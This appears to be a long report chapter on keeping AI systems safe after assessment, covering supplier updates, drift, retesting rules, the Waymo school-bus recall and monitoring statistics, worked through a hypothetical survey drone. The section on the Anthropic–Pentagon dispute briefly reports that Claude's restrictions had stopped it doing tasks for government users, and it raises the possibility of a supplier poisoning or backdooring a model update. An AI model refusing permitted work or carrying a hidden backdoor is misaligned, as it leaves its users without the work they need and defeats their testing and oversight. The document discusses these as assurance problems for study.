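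Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish what they expect of military suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documents and test methods. They argue that suppliers could then design for the requirements from the start, which would save both sides time. This may appeal to those who want faster purchases. Small civilian buyers could also benefit, because a maker that has already prepared the records for an army can supply them to others at little extra cost.

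If the evidence still isn't available, the company should assume less about the product. It might fly only over fields that someone has checked are empty. The company would lose some customers, but it would not have to rely on a detector it can't examine.

### A model that its supplier can change

Some suppliers sell AI as a service and update it continually, usually through the cloud. Goussac and Boulanin point out that this undermines two assumptions of ordinary procurement: that the buyer receives a finished product, and that established methods exist for testing and certifying it. If the survey aircraft's maker can change the detector remotely, the aircraft may behave differently a few days after passing its trials. The company could not keep its assurance case valid without the right to be notified of updates and to approve them.

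A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 was partly about this kind of control. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed from military systems within 180 days. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations.

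The federal court in California rejected that account on 27 August. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. To change Claude's behaviour there, Anthropic had to train a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each version before approving it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. The judge found no basis for suspecting sabotage, and observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. She held that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

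On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The law in that case is broader, applying to anyone, not only an adversary, who might manipulate how a product works and so block or disrupt its use (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

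The majority thought that shaping each new version was enough to make Anthropic a risk, even without a remote switch or bad intentions, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not believe Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority had "no quarrel" with the California decision under the narrower law, so the two rulings can stand together. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling was still in force in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

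The Pentagon worries that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

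The two courts disagreed more about the law and how far to trust Anthropic than about how the technology works. Both recognised that Anthropic exerts its influence through new versions of the model, so an assessor's judgement depends largely on whether the buyer's tests would catch an unwanted change. Testers can fairly easily catch a refusal that the supplier has announced by giving the new version the relevant tasks and seeing whether it declines. A hidden backdoor is much harder to find in any supplier's learned models, including those from suppliers that accept any lawful use.

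A supplier's restrictions can also contain useful evidence about a product's operating envelope. Anthropic, for example, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company's objection to mass surveillance had more to do with law and values. A buyer that insists on every lawful use becomes responsible for showing that the product is fit for each one. If suppliers believe that stating a limit could get them excluded, some may state fewer limits, and assessors would lose a warning that is hard to get from anyone else.

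A contract can give a buyer time to leave, although no clause on testing or notice could have settled who decides what Claude is for. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move. A right to keep running an accepted version for a year would have covered about twice that period. The majority's remark about amber still applies, because an old version falls behind newer ones and keeps its known faults. A right to keep flying its tested detector until the end of the season would probably give the survey company enough time to find another supplier.

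## Systems that change after they are assessed

Even if a survey company uses the same tested detector all season, the conditions around it change. The crops grow taller, pickers arrive in July, dust scratches the lens, and an operator who has watched three hundred uneventful flights pays less attention to the next one. Engineers call such changes drift. Kapusta and colleagues list changed input data, worn sensors, failing actuators and material fatigue among its causes. They also count learning in use as drift, because it alters the system from within. They therefore argue that a declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it.

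### Which part of the risk changes

A formula helps to separate the kinds of change. The risk at time t is the loss to expect from the system as it then is, in the conditions it then meets:

R_t = sum over all conditions c of D_t(c) × L(f_t, c)

Here f_t is the whole system, including its hardware and the people who run it. D_t(c) is the share of flights made in condition c, and L(f_t, c) is the system's average loss in that condition. To keep the arithmetic simple, the loss for a flight is 1 if the aircraft comes within 30 metres of a bystander and 0 otherwise, so R_t is the failure rate per flight.

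| Change | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer update | f_t | The maker retrains the detector |
| Learning during use | f_t, through what the system has met in D_t | A vehicle gets stuck and changes how it picks a route |
| New surroundings | D_t | A farmer replaces wheat with sunflowers |
| New mission | D_t, and often what counts as a loss | The company starts searching for missing people |
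| Adapting adversary | D_t, in response to f_t | Someone finds a pattern that hides people and prints more of it |
| Operator habits | f_t | The person on the operator link stops watching the screen |

Suppose the aircraft fails on 1 flight in 1,000 when nobody is kneeling in the field, and on 30 percent of flights when somebody is. In spring, somebody is kneeling on 1 percent of flights, so the failure rate is (0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.3), or about 0.4 percent. In July, somebody is kneeling on 10 percent of flights, and the failure rate rises to about 3.1 percent, nearly eight times the spring rate, with no change to the software.

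Suppose the maker releases an update that halves the failure rate with kneeling people, to 15 percent, but doubles the rate on other flights, to 2 in 1,000. The overall failure rate falls from 3.1 to 1.7 percent in July but doubles over empty winter fields. The update reduces failures only where somebody is kneeling on more than about 1 flight in 150, so the maker can't tell a customer that the new version is safer without knowing where the customer flies.

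New missions can change D_t just as much. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite and was designed for a minor conflict, but that commanders later need in a war where the enemy jams the signal. A change of mission can also alter the loss. If the survey company starts searching for missing people, a detector that overlooks someone lying in a ditch has failed even if the aircraft never comes near that person.

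When an adversary adapts, the two terms are no longer independent. D_t gets worse because f_t has a weakness, and it worsens fastest after somebody publishes that weakness. Updates therefore have a benefit that ordinary testing doesn't measure, because an opponent who has spent months finding a pattern may have to start again when the detector changes. But the pattern may equally well survive the update, so somebody has to test it on the new version.

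Changes in operator habits are easy to overlook because no engineer makes them. Suppose the automatic parts of the aircraft would fail on 2 flights in 1,000, and an attentive operator prevents half of those failures. If she becomes complacent and prevents only a tenth of them, the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 0.18 percent. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a Pentagon toolkit on responsible AI, tells teams to watch for operators losing their skills as well as for drift in data. A better detector can speed up the loss of skill, because an operator who rarely has to step in gets little practice.

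### Systems that learn while in use

The survey aircraft's detector changes only when its maker sends a new version. Some systems could adjust themselves as they work, which the Department of Defense calls dynamic learning. The department says dynamic learning is not yet widespread, and that a test result describes such a system only as it was when tested.

Its example is a driverless vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, and in the same woodland it would look like an improvement because the vehicle gets stuck less often. Elsewhere, the vehicle might avoid a safe dirt track or take a longer route around a ploughed field. Testers therefore have to work out what the vehicle has learned and test the vehicle on other brown ground. The mistake may also persist, because a vehicle that avoids brown ground never gathers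 the experience that would show most of it to be safe.

Learning can also erase skills that a system seldom uses. The department warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning in use eventually replaces nearly all of the original training. The danger is greater when everyday work doesn't cover the situations that matter most. For example, if an aircraft must make an emergency landing on 1 flight in 10,000 and learns only from its own flights, there is about a 61 percent chance that its first 5,000 flights will give it no practice at emergency landings.

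The loss would barely change average performance. If the aircraft used to fail 10 percent of emergency landings and now fails all of them, its overall failure rate rises by only 0.009 percentage points. A random sample of 3,000 flights would probably contain no emergency landings. The remedy is to repeat a fixed set of tests for rare skills after every round of learning, though the department notes that some systems are hard to retest in this way. Ordinary retraining can also cause forgetting, so the maker of the survey aircraft needs such tests even though the aircraft's detector never learns in flight.

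If 200 aircraft in a fleet each learn from their own fields, they become 200 different systems, and a clean record for one provides less and less evidence about the others. The maker could train them all on pooled data, but then a mistake learned over one farm would reach every customer.

There are good reasons to accept some change after assessment. The Department of Defense thinks a trustworthy system that learns could have a large advantage over one that responds predictably to an enemy, and it lists failing to use such learning among the risks. The 2023 declaration on military AI doesn't rule out such learning, but calls for states to make sure, for example by monitoring, that self-learning or continuously updated systems have kept their critical safety features.

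### How much old evidence survives an update

After an ordinary update, the maker has results from thousands of test flights of the old version, which nobody will fly again. Discarding them all seems wasteful because the new version is mostly the same, but counting them in full would be reckless.

Imagine sending both versions on the same flight. If they behave alike, the new one fails only if the old one does. Every failure of the new version must therefore fall among the flights on which the old version failed or those on which the two behaved differently, which gives

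P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version failed) + P(the versions behave differently)

Suppose the old version failed on 1 flight in 1,000 and the two versions behave differently on 1 flight in 50. The bound on the new version's failure rate is 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021. The maker can now claim only that the new version will fail on no more than about 1 flight in 48, which is useless for a machine that flies near people.

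The bound is so weak because it treats every difference as a failure. Most differences are harmless, such as stopping for a scarecrow that the old version ignored, and some are the improvements that the maker wanted. If assessors examine the differing flights, they can replace the last term:

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version failed) + P(the versions behave differently) × P(new version fails, given that they differ)

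If at most 5 percent of the differing flights are harmful, the bound becomes 0.001 + (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.002. That is twice the old rate, which the company may be able to accept.

By the 3/*n* rule for clean runs, assessors need about 60 flights on which the two versions differ, all without a failure, to support the 5 percent figure. Only 1 flight in 50 differs, so finding 60 takes about 3,000 paired flights. The method saves time only when a computer can run both versions on recorded or simulated flights and pick out the 60 that need a closer look, because 3,000 clean flights of the new version alone would support a rate of 0.001. At 20 flights a day, a team can fly 60 in three days, while 3,000 would take 150 days.

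### What the calculation assumes

All the probabilities must refer to the same conditions. If the maker measured the 0.001 in spring, it can't use that figure for July, when the old version fails far more often. Comparing the two detectors won't reveal the higher failure rate, because they can agree in every case while both miss the same kneeling picker.

Assessors must also pair the trials, testing both versions in the same field and light, with the same people. If the old version flies on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, the wind and the pickers will have changed as well. One solution is to carry the new detector on board and record its output while the old one stays in control. Assessors should also compare repeated runs of the old version, since a gust or a delay in the computer can make identical software behave differently. If those runs differ on 1.5 percent of flights, most of the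 2 percent is unrelated to the update.

"Behave differently" needs an exact definition. No two flights follow exactly the same path, so assessors might ignore differences of less than half a metre. But then the old version could stop 30.3 metres from a bystander and the new one at 29.9. The two flights would count as alike even though only the new version breached the 30-metre limit, and the inequality would fail. Assessors can prevent this by judging the old version against a stricter limit of 30.5 metres.

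A supplier's claim that two versions are nearly identical calls for caution. If an aircraft makes 600 decisions per flight and the versions disagree on 1 decision in 10,000, with each disagreement independent of the others, they will disagree at least once on about 6 percent of flights.

Sampling error makes the bound looser, because all three numbers are estimates. If each estimate has 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15 percent. The assessor therefore needs more than 95 percent confidence in each estimate to have 95 percent confidence in the bound. With 3,000 clean flights of the old version, 60 differences in 3,000 paired runs and no failure among the 60, the bound is about 0.003 instead of 0.002.

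An assessor could also give old evidence partial credit. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's summary of research for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes Bayesian methods for combining a contractor's tests with the military's own. These methods revise an estimate as evidence arrives. After an update, an assessor might count each old flight as half a flight, so that 3,000 clean flights count as 1,500 and support a failure rate of about 0.002. Another 1,500 clean flights of the new version would bring this back to 0.001. The weakness of this approach is that the weight of one half is a judgement, whereas paired runs at least measure how much the versions differ.

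### Why old recordings mislead

Replaying recorded flights is the cheapest way to compare versions, but it works only until the new version makes a different decision. Suppose the old version flew straight down a row, and the new version's detector, given the recording, reports a person twelve seconds in. The new version would have turned left, but the recording continues straight ahead. Every later image comes from a flight the new version would not have made, and the recording doesn't show hazards that may lie to the left, such as a wire.

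A replay can therefore find the first point at which the versions decide differently and count the flights on which this happens, but it can't establish whether the new decision was harmful. For that, the assessor needs a simulator that can render what lies to the left, or a real flight in a similar field. The recording also can't show how people would react to the new decision. A picker who sees the aircraft turn towards her may stand up or run, but the picker in the recording goes on working.

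Recordings also come only from places where the old system went. If the old planner kept away from hedges, the maker has few close images of them, and a new planner that flies nearer to hedges will look good in replay because the difficult images are missing.

### When a change calls for reassessment

Rules for autonomous weapons, medical software and civilian AI in Europe differ on when a maker must have a system reassessed.

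The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires a new senior review for some modified autonomous weapons. The requirement applies when the algorithms, intended missions, intended surroundings, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that the new version falls outside what officials approved. Officials must then approve the new version twice, as they would a new weapon. These criteria cover most of the kinds of change in the table above, including adaptation by adversaries, which many rules about updates do not cover, but they leave out operator habits. Because the directive refers to "intended" surroundings, a weapon's actual surroundings can change without triggering a new review, although the armed services still have a separate duty to watch for such changes.

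Testing has a separate, lower threshold. The extract in the Department of Defense's guidebook says that changes made after initial operational testing must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers also look for new operating states, which are modes such as searching or returning home. Each new or revised state is tested, and a change in what moves the system from one state to another may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. A check for new states could miss a retrained detector, because the aircraft would have the same modes as before but behave differently in all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* interprets the directive as covering this case, giving machine learning as an example of a change that requires retesting.

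The directive has other gaps. It exempts unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a military version of the survey aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the deputy defence secretary may waive the senior review for "urgent military need". Much of the retesting depends on directions from the operational test office, whose staff Hegseth cut in 2025.

The text is also changing. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update, which was due by 3 September, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the annual reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Also in June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the 2023 review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would make the test office responsible for checking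 that weapons work against adapting adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

American medical regulation allows the makers of medical devices to have some changes authorised in advance. Ordinarily, the maker of a cleared device must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans", and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The ordinary rule still applies to any change outside the plan.

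Such a plan would suit the survey aircraft. Its maker could commit to retraining the detector on photographs from new farms, keeping the same camera and purpose, and releasing a new version only if it detects standing adults at 65 metres, and kneeling adults, at least as often as the assessed version. An assessor could examine these commitments before there is pressure to release an update. The plan would not cover changes the maker did not foresee, and a vague plan could permit almost any change.

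The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the Act's requirements) when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that go on learning, changes that the provider specified beforehand don't count as substantial modifications, much as under an FDA plan. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and leaves most requirements for uncrewed aircraft to aviation law. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

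These rules all apply when somebody makes or plans a change. Tradewind AI asks for updated assessments in a much broader set of cases: new features, training data unlike the original, drift, newly discovered risks, and even changes in society or geopolitics. That list covers almost anything, so a team with limited time still has to decide which changes matter.

### Ten small updates

A series of updates that each look trivial tests these rules better than a large change, which attracts attention. The survey aircraft's detector originally detects a standing adult at 80 metres. The aircraft needs 35 metres to react and stop, so it must detect the person at 65 metres to stop 30 metres away. Suppose that each of ten updates reduces needless stops for scarecrows but shortens the detection range by two metres.

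After seven updates, the range is 66 metres and the aircraft still halts 31 metres away. The eighth update cuts that distance to 29 metres, one metre less than the central claim of the assurance case requires. After the tenth, the aircraft halts only 25 metres away, although no single update reduced the range by more than two metres.

| Rule | Basis for comparison | The ten updates |
|---|---|---|
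| Directive 3000.09, if the aircraft were an autonomous weapon | What senior officials approved | They should eventually trigger a review, but the directive gives no figure for "substantially" |
| FDA's ordinary rule, if it were a medical device | The version that the FDA last cleared | The accumulated loss counts, so the maker should apply again once it is significant |
| A change plan of the FDA type | Whatever limits the plan sets | A fixed minimum of 65 metres stops the eighth update |
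| EU AI Act, if it applied | The assessed requirements and purpose | The eighth should count if compliance depended on 65 metres; the definition doesn't say how to add up earlier changes |

The worst rule would compare each version only with its predecessor. If a change plan allowed any update that was no more than 5 percent worse than the current version, ten successive updates could each make the system worse and still pass. Researchers who compare new drugs with existing ones call this problem "biocreep". Each drug is nearly as good as the last, but after several rounds the newest may be much worse than the first.

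The update inequality has the same weakness. If the original failure rate is 0.001 and each of the ten updates can add another 0.001, the final bound is 0.011. The true rate may be much lower, because later updates can correct earlier ones, but nobody has shown that it is. Comparing the tenth version directly with the original usually gives a tighter bound. If the two differ on 12 percent of flights and 5 percent of those differences are harmful, the bound is 0.007.

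The maker should therefore routinely compare every version with the last fully assessed one. It could also set a limit on accumulated change, such as 5 percent of flights, beyond which an independent assessor must reassess the system. Kapusta and colleagues call for revalidation that is "periodic or event-driven". Gradual change requires both, because each event may look too small to act on, and a yearly check could come eleven months after an update that needed immediate attention.

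### Waymo and the school buses

Driverless cars show how hard it can be to tell whether an update has worked. In autumn 2025 in Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing. By 20 November the city's school district had counted 19 cases, including one in which a pupil was still in the road. It said five happened in November, after Waymo had said it had updated its software to solve the problem.

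In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. American regulators call any formal repair of a safety defect a recall, even if no car goes to a garage. The repair was a software update, which Waymo said all the affected cars had received by 17 November. It reported no injuries.

The district reported further violations after the recall update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened an inquiry. According to its preliminary report, a car stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

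It is less clear how much the update helped. A count of violations means little without the number of stopped buses the cars met, and that number falls during school holidays regardless of the software. Replaying old recordings could show that the new version would stop for a bus that the old one drove past, but not whether it would set off again too soon, because the recorded car had already left.

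The January case also shows why f_t has to include people. A test of the driving software alone might have counted that encounter as a success up to the moment the assistant answered. An update that makes cars ask for help more often gives the assistants more chances to be wrong, so a proper test of the update must also cover their screens, training and workload.

### Urgent fixes and slow tests

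Waymo had reason to hurry, since its cars would have kept driving past buses on the old software while it waited for a perfect update. A manufacturer in this position has to weigh the harm the existing fault does while an update is being tested against the harm a bad update could do.

Suppose that a company's 200 survey aircraft make a total of 2,000 flights a day and fail on 1 in 1,000, or two a day. An update should halve that rate, but there is a 5 percent chance that it contains a new fault that raises the rate to 1 percent, or 20 failures a day. The company would take 30 days to notice the fault and restore the old version. In that time, the faulty update would cause 540 more failures than the old version would have. Since the chance of such a fault is 5 percent, the expected number of extra failures from it is 27.

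Testing the update for 150 days would allow 150 failures that the update could have prevented, which is much worse than releasing it untested. A three-day check of the flights on which the versions differ would allow three. If the check caught nine bad updates in ten, the expected harm from the rest would be 2.7 failures, for a total of 5.7. The short check is therefore much better than either the long test or no test.

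The result depends heavily on how quickly someone notices a bad update. If noticing took a year instead of a month, releasing the update untested would cause about 330 extra failures on average, and the 150-day test would be better than no test. The three-day check would still be the best option, provided it caught more than about 55 percent of bad updates. Collecting data from systems in use, and giving someone the power to act on it, therefore affects how much testing is sensible before release.

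These calculations count all failures as equally bad and compare only waiting with installing, though there are often other options. While the maker checks a fix for the problem with kneeling people, the company can keep its aircraft away from fields with workers in them. Using five test sites would cut a 150-day trial to 30 days. The maker can also send the update to ten aircraft first, although at 100 flights a day between them, they might need weeks to reveal a fault that appears on 1 flight in 2,000.

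The assurance case can narrow the tests further. A new motor controller affects the claim that stopping takes at most 25 metres, so assessors should measure braking again, but they may not need to repeat the trials of the detector's range. This works only if the parts are as separate as the design drawings suggest. For example, a seemingly harmless update to the maintenance software can slow the computer it shares with the planner. Limits that stay fixed while the rest of the system changes can also make some retesting unnecessary, but only for the dangers they cover.

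Security repairs are harder to delay because publishing one may show attackers where the weakness is. The old version's failure rate could then climb within days. It would be reasonable to release such a repair after a brief check and finish the fuller tests afterwards, with a deadline for either completing them or withdrawing the update. A waiver for urgent military need could carry a similar deadline.

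Withdrawing an update requires preparation. Tradewind AI tells teams to plan how they will roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways, and to ask whether installing updates will make the system unavailable at a dangerous time. If a team restores the earlier version, the evidence for that version applies again, as long as the conditions still match those of the original tests. If the update fixed a security flaw, rolling it back reintroduces the flaw, which attackers may now know about. For a system that learns in use, the maker must have saved a copy from before the learning went wrong, and must be able to work out when that happened.

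## Continuous monitoring of systems in use

The case for releasing an update after a three-day check assumed that somebody would notice a bad version within 30 days. That assumption is doubtful for the survey aircraft, because when the detector misses a person, the flight's record looks normal. Noticing a bad version requires continuous monitoring, which means continually collecting and assessing data from systems in use, with someone empowered to act on it.

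*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring more loosely, as any measurement of a system after it enters at least partial use, whether or not anyone can act on the result. Its six categories cover whether the system still works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. That breadth suits a survey of the field, but a company could collect all six kinds of data and be no safer if nobody had the authority to ground the aircraft.

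The study draws on 87 papers and three workshops in spring 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants wanted more monitoring but lacked trusted standards for it and often did not know what to measure. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The study focuses on generative AI. It reports opinions and gaps but does not measure how well any method works.

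### From the assurance case to a list of measurements

The survey company has an easier start than most of those participants, because its assurance case already lists what has to stay true. Each step in the argument suggests something to measure in flight. The limits here are invented:

| Step in the assurance case | What to measure | How to learn the right answer | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|---|
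| The detector finds people at 80 metres or more | Distance at which it first reports each person | Earlier images from the same flight, which show when the person came into view | A person in plain view whom it first reports at under 65 metres |
| The aircraft responds within one second | Time from image to motor command | The aircraft's clock | Any slower response |
| Stopping takes at most 25 metres | Distance flown after the command to stop | Motion sensors and satellite navigation | Any longer stop |
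| Flights take place in daylight, in light wind, over low crops | Light, wind and crop height | Weather records and the operator's notes | Any flight outside these conditions |
| The aircraft stays at least 30 metres from every bystander | Closest approach to anyone | A second camera, checked images and reports from the field | More breaches than a statistical test allows |

The measurements in the first four rows can reveal a problem before anyone is in danger. If a worn motor lengthens the stopping distance to 26 metres, one step of the argument is false, but the aircraft still stops 44 metres from a person it detects at 80 metres, and the company can replace the motor that evening.

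The limits should be written down before the first commercial flight. The Department of Defense advises programmes to document how much risk they will tolerate and to specify acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment. There is almost always an explanation for a breach, such as low sun or an unusual hat, and it may be true. But a manager who can decide afterwards which breaches count will probably dismiss most of them.

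Robbins and colleagues want a system's assurance plan to state who monitors it and how, where reports of problems go, and how long the people responsible have to review a problem, fix it and check the fix. The survey company also needs one named person who can restrict or stop flights without asking the sales manager, and a deputy for when she is on holiday. She needs options short of grounding the fleet. For example, she could forbid flights over fields with workers in them, halve the speed, or restore the previous detector. If she can only do nothing or stop the business, she will tend to wait for more evidence.

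### Data that never arrives

If a flight produces 600 images of one megabyte each, a radio link that carries one megabit per second would need 80 minutes to send them, longer than the flight itself. The aircraft can therefore send its position, speed and detector reports as it flies, and store the images on a card for someone to collect after landing. No one can tell from the live data alone that the detector missed a person.

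Some logs will be missing because links drop and cards fail, and the company should record those flights as unknown, not as clean. If 2 percent of logs are missing, 20 flights in every 1,000 are unknown, while the failure rate the company is trying to measure may be 1 in 1,000. Flights with missing logs are also unlikely to be typical. An aircraft loses its link behind trees and barns, where a person can step out unseen, and a crash can destroy the card. The company should therefore set a separate limit for a rise in missing logs.

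This problem is harder for armies because a radio transmission can reveal a machine's position. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues also asked how to monitor systems on secure networks with no outside connection. An army can collect recordings when a machine returns, but it then learns least about the machines that are lost.

The images also show farm workers who never agreed to be filmed. The company could blur their faces, which leaves their posture visible, and for most flights keep only the seconds around each stop. It should also keep a random sample of whole flights, because the short clips would omit cases where the aircraft should have stopped but didn't. It should tell the workers about these full recordings and limit who can view them.

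### Misses that nobody notices

A picker who is looking down may not see the aircraft pass, and if she does, she may not know that it came too close or whom to tell. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 flights but the company hears of only one breach in ten, its records will show a rate of 1 in 10,000. The monthly count could also stay the same while failures become more common, for example if the failure rate doubles just as a bored operator starts to report half the proportion of breaches he did before.

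Operators can find more of the misses in several ways. In an open field, a person whom the detector first reports at 40 metres was almost certainly there at 80, so the later images can be used to identify misses in the earlier ones. This takes little extra work, but it cannot reveal a person whom the detector never reports. Thermal cameras on a few of the aircraft would catch some of those people, and staff would need to check only the images where the two cameras give different results. On a hot afternoon, though, the ground may be as warm as a person, so the thermal cameras could miss people too.

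Staff could also check flights at random. At two seconds an image, checking one flight takes 20 minutes and checking a hundred takes 33 hours. If 1 flight in 1,000 has a failure, there is about a 90 percent chance that a hundred flights contain none, so random checks are a poor way to estimate the failure rate. They are more useful for finding things the company has misunderstood, such as pickers working in a field it had listed as empty. A sign at the field gate with a phone number would also help, and would cost almost nothing.

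### Changes in the pictures

Many monitoring tools work without right answers, which are scarce. An input-drift detector compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the images from the aircraft's trials. A simple version tracks brightness and colour. A more sensitive one trains a small program to tell the old images from the new. If the program classifies the images correctly much more than half the time, the images have changed. Nobody has to mark where the people are, so the tool can raise an alarm on the first day of a change.

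A change in the images does not necessarily make the detector worse. When wheat turns from green to gold in August, nearly every image looks different, but the detector may find people just as well against the paler background. Harmless changes are more likely to set off an alarm when the fleet is large. If 200 aircraft make 2,000 flights a day between them, they take 1.2 million images, and a statistical test on that many images will pick up differences far too small to matter. The company therefore has to set the alarm by the size of the change, and it can learn which changes are harmful only by testing the detector with real or dummy people.

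Performance can also fall when the images hardly change. The aircraft fails nearly eight times as often in July as in spring because kneeling pickers return to the field. But if they are there on 1 flight in 10, and appear in 10 of that flight's 600 images, only 1 image in 600 across all flights shows them, and they fill a small patch of it. A tool that compares whole images would barely register them. It would be no better at detecting one hostile printed pattern in one field.

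Some tools track the detector's confidence scores. A falling average can reveal a dirty lens, because the dirt lowers the scores of everything the detector finds. But the average doesn't account for people the detector misses completely, because they receive no score.

An input alarm is therefore a good reason to run more tests or look at more images, but seldom to ground a fleet. The absence of input alarms is weak evidence that the system is working properly.

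### Twelve thousand flights

Outcome monitoring counts the failures themselves. It bears directly on the claim that people care about, but it is slow when failures are rare.

Suppose the failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000 flights, and the company learns of every failure. After each flight, it updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the whole record if the rate is 2 in 1,000, divided by the probability of that record if the rate is still 1 in 1,000. Each failure doubles the ratio, while each flight without a failure multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, so it takes about 690 flights without a failure to halve it.

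The company raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the average value of the ratio stays at 1 however many flights go by, and so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent. If the rate has doubled, the logarithm of the ratio rises on an average flight by

(0.002 × ln 2) + (0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999)) ≈ 0.00139 − 0.00100 = 0.00039

It has to reach ln 100, which is about 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by 0.00039 gives about 12,000 flights.

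A survey company that makes 2,000 flights a year would need six years to make 12,000 flights, by which time it will have replaced the aircraft. A hundred such companies that pooled their records would need about three weeks, and a fleet that makes 2,000 flights a day would need six days. A larger fleet shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of incidents in those 12,000 flights. At the doubled rate, the aircraft would still come too close to somebody about 24 times instead of 12.

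If the company hears of only one failure in ten, the test needs about 120,000 flights.

The figure of 12,000 also assumes that the rate doubles on the day the test begins. If it doubles after 10,000 good flights, the ratio will typically have fallen to about 1/20 by then, and the test will need nearly 20,000 more flights to reach 100. Engineers avoid this delay by never letting the ratio fall below 1, a method known as CUSUM. Whenever the doubling happens, CUSUM detects it about 10,000 flights later. However, the company no longer has a lifelong limit on false alarms and can expect a false alarm roughly every 450,000 flights, or every seven months for the fleet that makes 2,000 flights a day.

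A lower threshold is reached sooner. In the original test, the ratio reaches 10 after about 6,000 flights, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 10 percent. A threshold of 10 would be too low for grounding the fleet, but it might be about right for keeping aircraft away from fields with workers in them until somebody has investigated.

### What near misses assume

Near misses are more common than breaches, so they provide more information per flight. Suppose a near miss is a stop between 30 and 35 metres from a person, and ordinarily happens on 20 flights in 1,000. If near misses double along with breaches, to 40 in 1,000, the same kind of test adds about 0.0079 per flight and needs about 580 flights. By then the aircraft will probably have come too close to one person instead of 24. For a company that makes 2,000 flights a year, the wait falls from six years to three and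 a half months.

This depends on near misses and breaches having the same causes. If near misses rise by only a fifth while breaches double, even a test tuned to that small rise needs about 12,000 flights, so the company gains nothing. Near misses can also fall as breaches rise. A near miss occurs when the detector reports a person late. If the detector deteriorates further and does not report the person at all, the aircraft does not stop, and no near miss is counted. The company should therefore investigate a sudden fall in near misses as well as a rise. Some rises are harmless, for example when a new operator logs stops that the old one ignored.

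Investigating each real breach is the best check on the assumption that near misses are a fair guide to breaches. The assumption holds if most breaches come after a run of late stops for the same kind of person, but not if they occur without such warning.

### Testing after acceptance

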